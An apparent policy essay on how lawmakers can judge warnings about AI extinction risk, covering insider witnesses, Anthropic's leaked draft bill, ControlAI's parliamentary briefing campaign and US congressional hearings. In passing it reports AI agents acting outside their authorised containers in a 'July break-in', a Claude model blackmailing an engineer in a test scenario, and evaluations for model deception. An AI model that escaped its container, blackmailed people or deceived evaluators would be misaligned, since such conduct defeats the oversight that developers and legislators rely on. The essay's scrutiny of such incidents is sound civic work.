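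City lawmakers moved faster, with Julie Menin, Speaker of the New York City Council, asking Coxon to testify on 5 October alongside representatives of large AI companies while the council weighed a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Interest in Washington continued after the original post. Top Democrats demanded restrictions again in late November after Axios reported on safety alarms inside the companies, according to Mills's *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (2026).

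### What insiders know and what speaking costs them

Coxon's most quoted sentence is a claim about what his colleagues believe. He was well placed to know, and Hubinger and Marks soon confirmed that they believe it. This doesn't show that the colleagues are right. They work in the same place and have presumably heard the same arguments, so agreement among three of them is weaker evidence than three scientists reaching the same view separately.

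Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is more useful to a committee than his estimate of the probability of extinction. He runs the work in question, and if he is wrong, Anthropic can produce the plan. Insiders are most useful on questions like this: which tests the company skipped before a release, who overruled whom, and what happened to the people who objected. The unnamed Democrat told Solender that people who bring "extreme predictions" usually undermine their own credibility. A former employee speaking to a legislator like that should start with what they saw.

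Coxon gave up equity, so he probably didn't speak for money, but that doesn't make his forecast more likely to be right. Former employees can also have grievances, or new careers that depend on the warning. Current employees take a different kind of risk, as a dispute at OpenAI shows.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside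 evaluator that had investigated the July break-in. He says talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a legitimate rule about confidential material, and a researcher can break it while telling an evaluator something it needed to know. An outsider can't settle the matter without seeing the policy and the messages. A committee with subpoena power could ask for both, along with METR's version of events. Even if OpenAI is right about the rule, other employees may have learned to say less, and legislators depend on those employees to find out what happens inside the companies.

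A committee should decide what a witness needs before asking them to appear. A current employee may be willing to describe an incident in private but not on television, and a subpoena at least lets them say they had no choice. The committee's lawyers should first look at any confidentiality agreement. Testimony that repeats what is already in the newspapers is not worth the witness losing a job.

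### Company leaders

Executives know things that outsiders don't, such as what the next model can do, how many agents are running and what has already gone wrong, but they don't always share this information. On 24 August, Anthropic answered a letter from House Democrats about its agents' break-ins. Rep. Casar told Dario Amodei on 2 September that the answer was "insufficient" (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Anthropic had not released the logs the members asked for or addressed how many times in the past year a model deployed inside the company had acted outside its authorised container. Only the company can supply that number, which is more useful to a legislator than anyone's estimate of the likelihood of doom.

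Executives have also asked for regulation. The day after Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for national safety rules and "meaningful action over policy perfection". Representative Greg Landsman, a Democrat, thought this made the politics simple, saying "Everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated". But PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the industry's warnings "slamming into political intransigence", and President Trump rejected the calls to slow down.

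Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, objected to who was giving the warning. *Panic-inducing* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wrote to Amodei on 5 October, criticising an "alarmist approach" and calling the comments "panic-inducing". Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Moreno saw a contradiction in inviting ordinary Americans to share the company's growth while warning that its technology might end humanity. His objection has some merit, but a company that sells shares is supposed to tell buyers about serious risks, and an executive who kept quiet about the risk of extinction until after the sale would look worse.

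The more general charge is regulatory capture, in which a company gets the rules of its industry written to suit itself. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). He was still making the charge the following August. The reasoning, according to Fortune (2026), is that frightened officials adopt strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, and start-ups and open-source developers disappear.

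Townhall's *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (2026) extends the argument to the leading AI companies as a group. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had all backed slowing the most advanced models. It argues that their firms already have the data centres, lawyers and political access to survive audits and federal approvals, so a slowdown imposed on everyone would keep them in the lead.

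Critics on the left suspect the same executives of weakening the rules. In early October the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the Treasury secretary and other officials about a plan the National Cyber Director's office had drafted in May. The plan would have required a 60-day government evaluation of frontier models, then 75 days of testing with a limited set of users, and would have let the government block models that posed unacceptable risks. Citing press reports, the senators said that executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected and the administration made the plan voluntary. The administration later cut the testing window to 30 days, after Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly complained to Trump. 李 summarises the letter in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策，要求披露监管框架修改过程*. If those reports are accurate, some of the companies that publicly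 ask for binding rules opposed one in private. They may have had good reasons to dislike that draft, which is why the senators asked for the correspondence.

### Anthropic's draft bill

If Sacks is right, we would expect Anthropic to ask for heavy rules that crush smaller rivals, whereas if the critics on the left are right, we would expect it to ask for light ones. It became possible to check these predictions on 16 October, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

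Anthropic's leaked draft bill would not require the outside evaluators who test models to hold a licence. The government could block a dangerous model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the law would override some state laws. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that one reaction among safety advocates was to be "viscerally angry". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Anthropic's bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is today, and once passed it could prevent stronger legislation.

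Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had promoted the underlying ideas for months and that policymakers wanted to know how they would look as a bill. Anthropic shared the draft with a few offices. Cimino said it left out some of what the company wanted in law, partly because some ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy language. Anthropic also conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

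Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino's explanation at length and finds it inadequate. He argues that everyone understands a circulated draft is an opening request and not a wish list, but that an opening request also anchors the negotiation. In his view, offering this draft as late as September signalled that Anthropic could accept a weak law.

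The draft fits the left's suspicion better than Sacks's. A company trying to burden its competitors with compliance costs would be unlikely to propose easier terms than those already before Congress. The capture theory also fits poorly in Massachusetts, where a state senate proposal would require big developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* found that the large companies disagree about the proposal, which would be surprising if they all wanted regulation to keep out competitors.

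Anthropic may also have a commercial motive for supporting regulation. The former diplomat James Andrew Lewis told Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors," and the company also gives to a super PAC. Amodei answers that safety rules have to reach the whole industry to work. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a letter of 30 November in which he proposed five kinds of regulation, some of which Anthropic already follows voluntarily. He wrote that the aim in founding the company had been to reduce risk "for everyone in the industry", though he could have written this whether or not he was sincere.

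A legislator can judge a proposal without knowing Amodei's motives. The text shows who pays, who is exempt and what a regulator could do, and an aide can ask any executive about those points. If small developers are exempt, the argument that the bill would crush start-ups is much weaker. If the bill overrides stricter state laws, the executive should explain what the public gets in return.

### Academic scientists and independent evaluators

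Academic scientists can explain how the technology works and which claims have evidence behind them. They can also contradict a company without losing a job there. But most of them have no access to unreleased models, so they depend on what companies and evaluators disclose about the July break-in or the next training run. They also have interests of their own. Yann LeCun runs a start-up, and a scientist who has spent years warning of catastrophe, or mocking the idea, has a reputation to protect.

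Legislators have generally been willing to listen to scientists but slower to act on what they hear. The Senate briefings of 2023 gathered eminent people who disagreed, and the senators recorded the disagreement without resolving it. After Coxon's resignation, Sanders planned to convene experts for a bipartisan briefing. Warren and Blumenthal asked the administration whether it had consulted academics and independent evaluators, or only industry, when it changed its testing plan.

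Evaluators partly fill the gap between academic and company witnesses. At the September Senate hearing, Chris Painter of METR could describe what OpenAI's agents had done, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research could speak about testing models for deception. Neither needed a forecast to give useful testimony. Senators called them both, which suggests that evaluators are welcome witnesses, at least after an incident.

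Their independence has limits, though. Evaluators usually need the developer's permission to see a model, and one who embarrasses a company may not be invited back. Evaluators also gain business from laws that require testing. Under the Massachusetts proposal the developer would hire its own evaluator, much as a company hires its own auditor, which gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's draft raised a related problem, since without licences a developer could pick whoever asked the fewest questions. So a committee should ask evaluators who paid them, what the developer would not let them see, and whether the developer could edit the report.

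### Advocates and their funders

Campaigners who complain about corporate money should expect the same scrutiny. In September, Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic back several organisations that publish warnings about AI. Someone who hears from a company, a non-profit and a journalist on a fellowship may think they have three independent sources when the money for all three comes from the same circle of people.

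In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding AI fellows in congressional offices through the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would focus Congress on remote dangers and steer it towards licensing rules that would suit leading AI companies with ties to the foundation. Horizon replied that it is non-partisan and does not direct the fellows' work once they are placed.

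Congress has taken fellows paid by scientific societies since the 1970s, and a fellow answers to the member, who can ignore the advice. But an office with no other technical staff has little to check the advice against, and fellows may help decide which experts the member meets. Funders can influence the office without giving instructions if they choose fellows who already agree with them. As with a company, the remedy is to disclose who pays and make sure the member also hears from someone with different backers.

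The industry can hardly object to outside money in principle. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) records a jump in large AI companies' lobbying in the third quarter of the year, as regulation became more likely.

### A checklist for choosing witnesses

An aide can work through these questions before the invitations go out.

- **Disclosed interests.** Who pays the witness, and do they hold shares or options in an AI company? Would they gain customers, grants or a larger audience if the committee took their advice? Put the answers in the briefing packet, for critics of the warning as well as for supporters.
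- **Direct knowledge.** What did the witness see, test or decide personally? Keep this apart from what they predict, and find someone else for the parts they know only from the news.
- **A dissenting expert.** Has the committee invited the ablest person who thinks the warning is wrong or exaggerated? Someone who rejects only the proposed law is not a substitute for someone who disputes the danger.
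- **Someone acceptable to each party.** Which witness would the most sceptical member on each side actually listen to? Ask those members before the list is final. Moreno would probably discount Amodei, and Warren would want more than a company's word.
- **Separate backers.** Do two or more witnesses share an employer or a funder? If so, count them as one voice on any question where that matters.
- **Risk to the witness.** Could this person lose a job or face a lawsuit for answering, and is there a document or another witness that would do instead?

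For a hearing on the July break-in, the first witness might be Painter, who should say what access METR had and on whose terms. An OpenAI manager who ran the test could answer for the missing precautions. Sayash Kapoor or Arvind Narayanan would argue that ordinary security would have prevented the attack. The fourth witness might be a former military or intelligence official who has experience of cyberattacks, owns no AI stock and has the trust of both parties' members. Coxon would be a strong witness for a hearing on how competition between the companies affects their safety work, but a weaker one here because he worked on pretraining and had left OpenAI before July.

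## Briefing lawmakers one at a time

Most lawmakers do not sit on the committee that hears these witnesses, so campaigners ask to meet them privately. The fullest record of how such meetings go comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. By 5 May 2026, sixteen months after it began writing to British parliamentarians it had never met, 125 of them had signed its statement. According to an assessment of the campaign by lgonza and a co-author, this took more than 160 meetings and about three full-time advisers.

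### From a cold email to a signature

Leticia García Martínez, who leads the British briefings, first approached parliamentarians who already had an interest in AI. This was slow, so she began writing to people with no known interest, and more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. She kept emailing anyone who didn't answer, reasoning that members reply to whatever is at the top of their inbox at the right moment, so silence usually means bad timing. Nobody got angry, and some thanked her for persisting. She tries to end each meeting by asking which colleague she should see next.

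In Britain these emails usually lead to a meeting with the member. García Martínez counts 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026 in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, 126 of them with parliamentarians and 14 with staff alone. An MP typically has three to five staffers, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and some peers have none, so members seldom have an aide who could study the subject for them.

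The first meeting is usually with two advisers and lasts about 45 minutes. Most of the members García Martínez met had used ChatGPT occasionally and knew little else about AI. One staffer told her it was "only good for chicken recipes". She starts by handing over the list of people who signed the 2023 extinction statement, lets the member read it, and then explains what worries the signatories.

Two assumptions tend to make these briefings harder. Some members assume that if an AI system deceives people, an engineer must have programmed it to, so the briefer explains that developers train these systems on data rather than writing their behaviour line by line. One parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop a dangerous project. She suggests responding by asking whether boards always manage to prevent harm.

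ControlAI then asks the lawmaker to sign its four-sentence *Campaign Statement*. The statement notes that scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, praises specialised AI, and warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It ends by asking Britain to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The word "promise" is shrewd because Labour had committed to putting the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. Its MPs can therefore sign without opposing their own ministers, and opposition members can sign to complain about the delay.

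An adviser can also use a yes-or-no request to judge whether the briefing worked. Parliamentarians are polite and won't say that a meeting wasted their time, so García Martínez looks for actions such as signing, introducing a colleague or offering to sponsor an event in Parliament.

After a lawmaker signs, ControlAI hopes they will make a public statement and then act in parliament. Only a little over ten of García Martínez's 150 or so meetings were second meetings, although she may well have kept in touch by email. lgonza counts 20 public statements on extinction risk that came out of the briefings. Some signers became campaigners themselves. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the House of Lords, was "leading the charge". The campaign led to two Lords debates and a proposed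 amendment to a cybersecurity bill, and in September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drawn up, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

### What three advisers achieved

The three advisers collected 125 signatures in sixteen months, an average of 2.6 per adviser per month. They averaged 3.3 meetings each per month, or less than one a week. These averages don't show how the team divided the work, and García Martínez alone reports more than 150 meetings by February. The rates also depend on the start date. lgonza counts from December 2024, whereas García Martínez says she was already briefing members and asking for signatures in September. Over twenty months, the signature rate falls to 2.1.

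lgonza also puts the signers at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, which is too high. The figure works only if one divides 125 by roughly 1,400, about the number of MPs and peers at Westminster, and 32 of the signers sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The 93 Westminster signers make up 6.6% of Westminster. If we add the 279 seats that the three devolved legislatures had at the time, all 125 signers make up 7.4% of the total.

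According to lgonza, about 48.5% of the members who did not already support the campaign signed after a briefing. Even if all 160 meetings had been first briefings with such members, that rate would give only 78 signatures, and some were second visits or involved only staff. Around 50 people must therefore have signed without a briefing. lgonza credits five to ten signatures to emails from constituents, and the rest of these people presumably agreed by email or heard about the campaign from colleagues.

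That fits García Martínez's account of how support grew. The first ten signatures were the hardest, because nobody could point to a colleague who had already taken the risk. From ten to about 40 or 50, support rose steadily as the briefings went on. It then grew faster as supporters introduced colleagues, meetings became easier to get, and members who saw names they trusted on the list became more willing to sign. The success rate of the briefings also rose, from one in three over the first 70 or so to about 60% for the later ones, as inferred from the overall rate of 48.5%.

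The acceleration in signatures did not last. The campaign had passed 100 supporters by December 2025, when the Guardian reported the milestone and TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* also covered it. Support reached 125 in early May, a gain of about five a month, compared with an average of nearly eight over the whole period. By then the advisers may have turned to debates and amendments, or run out of members who were easy to persuade. A campaigner copying the method should expect a slow start and shouldn't assume the faster pace that follows will last.

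### Practical lessons

García Martínez found that Labour and Conservative meetings felt similar on the whole, though she had expected them to differ. A member's own history, such as a computing background or past work on a regulation, mattered more than party. She gives every party the same message, because members talk to each other and will stop trusting an adviser who tells the other side something different. Members who sign also have to defend their signature to constituents, so they need an argument they can repeat in their own words.

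Halfway through one explanation, a parliamentarian stopped García Martínez and asked for a next step, because being "very aware" of the danger didn't help them decide how to act. A backbencher can't halt the development of superintelligence, but can sign a statement, question a minister or speak in a debate. García Martínez now brings up such steps early in the conversation, before the size of the problem makes the member give up on it.

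She also tells members when a question is outside her expertise and how sure she is of her answer. Many people in Parliament are trying to influence members, so sounding confident doesn't impress them. Candor about AI also matters because eminent scientists disagree, and a member who hears Yann LeCun on the radio the following week will remember whether the adviser mentioned this.

Advisers should decide before the meeting what they would give up. In García Martínez's example, an adviser on carbon pricing who would accept either a tax or tradable permits has room to bargain. An adviser who wants independent evaluation of AI models could insist on the testing but compromise on which agency supervises it.

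The staffers and MPs who first saw ControlAI's statement all predicted that no lawmaker would sign a text containing the word "extinction". García Martínez says that at times she believed them, but more than 100 parliamentarians then signed. She now asks how many people a piece of feedback comes from, and wants far more evidence before changing something central than before changing a detail.

She was right to persist in this case, because the staffers were guessing how other people would react, and ControlAI could find out by asking those people. But a stubborn campaigner could use the same rule to ignore good advice for years. Setting a limit on refusals in advance would help. If 30 members in a row refuse to sign, the text needs changing, because the true success rate is probably below 10%. A 10% rate would produce such a run only about one time in 25.

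### Washington and Ottawa

The method is older than ControlAI's campaign. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* describes 50 to 70 meetings that Akash held in May and June 2023 while working at the Center for AI Safety. A short mass email to staffers who handled technology policy secured most of the meetings. ChatGPT was new, and staffers badly wanted someone to answer basic questions.

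Akash had expected ridicule but met very little. Many staffers seemed worried about extinction and were glad that somebody else was working on it, but that did not mean they would work on it themselves. About one office in ten was considering introducing a bill or helping to lead work on someone else's. The trip's main achievement was probably finding roughly four staffers, three Democrats and a Republican, who cared a lot about the danger and were well placed to help advance a bill.

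Akash's 6 to 8% (four out of 50 to 70) and ControlAI's 48.5% measure different things. Akash was counting useful allies, and nobody has counted how many of the 125 British signers would qualify. Akash also mostly met legislative assistants and correspondents, who advise members but can't commit them to a position, so there was no signature to ask for.

Many staffers in those meetings asked for draft legislation, but Akash had none. A policy paper of more than 20 pages was far too long, and a printed one-page summary worked better. Akash mentioned loss of control only as one item in a longer list of dangers, and would now emphasize it more. Several of the friendly staffers were later introduced to the founder of the Center for AI Policy, a new advocacy group. *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk* reports that the group had met with more than 50 staffers and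 was working on a model bill.

ControlAI has worked in Washington since mid-2025. According to lgonza, it met 18 members of Congress and staff from over 90 offices in about nine months, with little more than one full-time employee. That is about 3% of the 535 voting members and 17% of their offices. ControlAI asks American lawmakers for a global prohibition on superintelligence, which is more than it asked of British lawmakers. Its published results in Washington are counts of meetings, which amount to attention on the scale of uptake.

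Canada is the better test of whether the method works in other countries. Samuel Buteau, formerly a safety scientist in Yoshua Bengio's group, does most of the work there. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, written under the name Ishual (2026), he says he has briefed over 135 lawmakers since July 2025, nearly a third of the federal parliament. More than 40 Canadian parliamentarians, or about 9%, publicly support a statement that asks Canada to negotiate an international prohibition on superintelligence. This request is stronger than the one made at Westminster, yet it has won over a larger share of parliament.

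The Canadian total may overstate the campaign's success, however. In the Canadian version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, Martin Champoux signs "on behalf of the MPs of Bloc Québécois", a party with about twenty seats. If the 40 includes each of those MPs, around half the names came from a single party's decision. Signing up a whole party at once is a useful shortcut for a campaigner, but it doesn't mean that each MP heard the case and agreed with it.

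ControlAI has also testified before four Canadian parliamentary committees. In *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, its founder, Andrea (2026), credits the organisation's work with leading to a series of hearings on AI risk. *The remarkable story of AIGS Canada* describes a volunteer-backed group that was already educating policymakers in Ottawa about catastrophic AI risks when ControlAI arrived, and Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton also talk to governments. No one knows how many of the hearings would have happened without ControlAI.

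### How much the British figures prove

lgonza and the co-author belong to the Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. Much of their data comes from ControlAI, which also commented on their draft. They disclose all of this and ask for criticism. The signatures themselves are easy to check, because the names are public. Their conclusion is another matter. They rank further funding for ControlAI among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction, and a count of signatures can't support that.

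They base the case partly on a comparison with eight other British campaigns. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Campaign | What it asked for | Names gathered | Time | Staff working on Parliament | Names per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Sign a statement for binding AI regulation | 125 | 16 months | About 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour | Back the Climate and Nature Bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
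| People's Pledge | Support a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Join a caucus with broad principles | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | 2–3 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Sign open letters against climate policies | About 50 | 3 years | 0.5–2, informal | 8–33 |
| Friends of the Earth, Big Ask | Sign a parliamentary motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |
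| Results UK | Join all-party groups on development | 375 | 40 years | 6–8 | 1–2 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Sign an online pledge | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | 1–3 | Not comparable |
| Greenpeace, Climate Vote | Pledge to vote on climate | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Unknown | Not comparable |

lgonza concludes that ControlAI's briefings produced more endorsements per staff member than Zero Hour's campaign among constituents. The figures don't bear this out. ControlAI's 31 falls in the middle of Zero Hour's range, and Zero Hour was asking members to back a particular bill, which is arguably the bigger commitment. The long-running groups look feeble partly because of the arithmetic. Dividing forty years of membership by forty says little about how fast Results UK recruited when it was new, and ControlAI's own rate was already falling by its second year.

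The comparison shows that ControlAI recruited quickly for a small group that started without contacts or a familiar cause. It also shows the limits of a list of supporters. The Big Ask got 64% of all MPs to sign its motion, a much easier request than ControlAI's, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. ControlAI has the support of about 7% of MPs. Such lists can also shrink, as the Conservative Environment Network's did after the 2024 election, from more than 130 MPs to 49.

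Selection is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to repeat the 48.5%. Andrea says the British campaign began with cold outreach to all lawmakers. If so, fewer than one in ten accepted a meeting, and those who did were presumably more curious or more worried about AI than those who ignored the emails. We therefore can't use the rate to predict what would happen if ControlAI briefed the rest. lgonza accepts that some signers might have reached the same view without a briefing.

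According to lgonza, government records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 show that ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, and it is much easier to get a meeting with a backbencher than with a minister. But ministers control Parliament's timetable, and ControlAI would eventually need their agreement.

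It is unclear what signing commits an MP to. The critique *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* picked five MPs at random from the list and searched for what they had said about AI. One, Ben Lake, had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, the search found either nothing or remarks on deepfakes and data centres' effect on the climate. The sample is tiny, and a web search can miss things said in Parliament, but lgonza's own count of 20 public statements from 125 signers also suggests that most signers have not spoken out.

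The "binding regulation" that signatories supported could cover anything from mandatory incident reports to the scheme García Martínez described in 2025. That scheme includes a new regulator, licences for training large models and for the cloud companies that host them, and powers to prohibit superintelligence and even AI systems that access outside networks. Someone who signed to hold Labour to its promise has not endorsed that whole scheme or a ban on superintelligence.

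A later letter gives some idea of how many lawmakers would go further. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that on 11 September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill, which would ban superintelligence, and that the government declined. In May, 93 members at Westminster had signed the milder statement. The lists overlap. John McDonnell and Zac Goldsmith are on both, while the broadcaster and peer Floella Benjamin signed the letter but is not among the statement's listed supporters. The letter shows more support for a ban than a sceptic might have predicted from the statement's cautious wording. But the July break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation happened between the statement and the letter, so we can't infer from the letter what its signers wanted in May.

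Nobody has tested whether the signers could explain the best objection to what they signed, which the second stage of uptake requires. A campaigner's private briefing is a poor place to learn that objection because no opponent is present. MPs do have a neutral source in the House of Commons Library. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing the Library published in October 2026, introduces the risks and reports continuing disagreement about what they are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. An adviser who leaves MPs a copy may lose a few signatures, but the members who still sign will find it easier to defend their decision when a minister or journalist challenges it.

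## Hearings, closed briefings and dedicated committees

A group of legislators can test a warning better than one member can in a private briefing. They can put experts who disagree in the same room, question them about the same facts and ask again when an answer is evasive. Members of Congress have tried this with AI in several formats since 2023, from televised hearings to closed meetings. The format largely determined who could ask questions and whether outsiders could check what happened.

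### Signs of productive deliberation

Politicians will call almost any meeting about AI productive. Here, deliberation is productive if legislators test a claim against the evidence and the best objection to it, then produce something other legislators can act on. Anyone can check a video or transcript for five signs of this.

- **A shared factual record.** Members and witnesses argue from the same incident report or published experiment, and correct each other's mistakes about it.
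- **Dissent.** A qualified person disputes the warning itself, and a supporter of the warning has to reply.
- **Questions that follow the answers.** If an editor could shuffle the questions without anyone noticing, the members were reading from a list.
- **Members of both parties taking up the same point.** Two members who each mention AI, one about deepfakes and one about chips, don't meet this test.
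- **A product that reaches bill text.** Published reasons for not legislating count too.

### Six attempts in Congress

| When | Format | Who spoke | What members asked about | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Open Senate hearing | Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, Gary Marcus | Which rules to write, and what Altman feared | Two senators proposed licences for advanced models |
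| Autumn 2023 | Nine closed Senate forums | More than 150 executives, academics and campaigners | Innovation, jobs, elections and, in one forum, doomsday scenarios | A road map addressed to committees |
| 2024 | House task force | More than 100 experts, over ten months | AI policy in general | A report with 89 recommendations |
| June 2025 | Open House hearing on China | Thomas Mahnken, Mark Beall, Jack Clark of Anthropic | Chips, competition, misbehaving models, superintelligence | No joint bill on loss of control |
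| April 2026 | Informal House roundtable | Executives, academics and think tanks | Everything from fake pornography to human destruction | Advice from the panel |
| September 2026 | Closed Senate briefing | Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark, Ajeya Cotra | Not public | The organiser's own bill, a week later |

An open hearing is the best way to get a company to commit itself, because witnesses speak on the record and lying to Congress is a crime. The drawbacks are that hearings are filmed and time is short. Members usually get about five minutes each, and many use them for a speech or a list of prepared questions.

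Altman's appearance on 16 May 2023 was the first time he had "pleaded under oath" for Congress to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. He told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Blumenthal suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered by talking about jobs. Marcus pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that the senators still hadn't heard what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would do significant harm to the world.

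That exchange is a good argument for seating witnesses together, because a senator had given the witness an easier question and it took someone who knew the field to object. The panel also disagreed about the remedy, and Montgomery wanted rules for risky uses of AI but no new agency. That summer Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed federal licences, plausibly as a result of this hearing.

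### The June 2025 hearing

In June 2025 a House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why America must lead in AI. Witnesses included Mahnken, a defence strategist, and Beall, a former Pentagon official who works for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), goes through the video member by member, so readers can look for the five signs. Much of the discussion concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as a person.

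Members did share some facts. Anthropic had published an experiment in which its model Claude, placed in a fictional scenario, tried to blackmail an engineer. Clark mentioned it in his opening statement, and the Republican Neal Dunn asked whether an AI might use his bank information against him. Clark said no, because Anthropic publishes such research. As thezvi notes, that doesn't explain why Dunn shouldn't worry. Clark also expressed faith in safety testing, but Dunn didn't seem persuaded and replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better".

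Dissent was the weakest part of the hearing. In his written statement, which the U.S. House of Representatives published, Beall warned in strong terms of a race towards superintelligence that "cannot be won – only survived", separate from the familiar contest with China for commercial and military advantage. For this race he suggested a narrow dialogue with China and perhaps a treaty, if each side could verify what the other was doing. When Dunn asked Mahnken what mistakes Congress might make about AGI, Mahnken named weak export controls and overregulation, but didn't say whether he thought the race towards superintelligence was real. A witness such as Yann LeCun or Arvind Narayanan would have made Beall defend that claim.

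In the best follow-up, Dusty Johnson, a Republican, asked whether safety comes at the cost of speed. Clark said it didn't, and compared AI with cars, which sell better with airbags and seat belts. Johnson then put the same question to Mahnken, which gave the committee two answers to compare. Mahnken said that too much emphasis on safety could slow America down and that China was having no parallel debate.

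Other members ran out of time. Seth Moulton, a Democrat, asked Beall what an international agreement on military AI should cover. Beall began with missile systems and autonomous weapons, and time ran out as he reached superintelligence. Jill Tokuda, also a Democrat, covered two other subjects before asking whether a loss of control by any state, "including our own", could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with. She left no time for an answer, but a colleague who still had five minutes to use could have asked Beall for one.

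The hearing did better on bipartisanship. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes or describes safety questions and remarks from four Democrats and three Republicans. Tokuda's worry about control was similar to that of Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who asked about AI systems that conduct their own research. Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

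The China theme probably made it easier for members to ask about loss of control without seeming to favour Beijing, because everyone in the room agreed that America should win. But the theme also took up most of the time. Thezvi describes about 100 minutes of discussion that mostly concerned ordinary economic and security matters and sometimes touched on AGI. Both writers want Congress to take AGI more seriously, and a reader who sees only the best quotations will get too favourable an impression of the discussion.

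Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, told the hearing about an AGI Safety Act, but he was already working on it, so the hearing did not prompt it. That week, he and the Republican chair, John Moolenaar, introduced a different bill, which would stop the federal government from using Chinese AI models. The hearing may have had a more lasting influence on Moran, who helped found a caucus on AI safety 17 months later, though much else happened in between.

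### Behind closed doors

In a closed meeting, a senator can ask a basic question without embarrassment, and a witness can describe something that would be unwise to broadcast. For *Deliberative Politics in Action* (2004), Jürg Steiner and colleagues coded speeches from several national legislatures and found that members treated each other's arguments with more respect behind closed doors but gave fuller reasons for their positions in public. Closed meetings may therefore improve the tone while making it easier to assert something without defending it.

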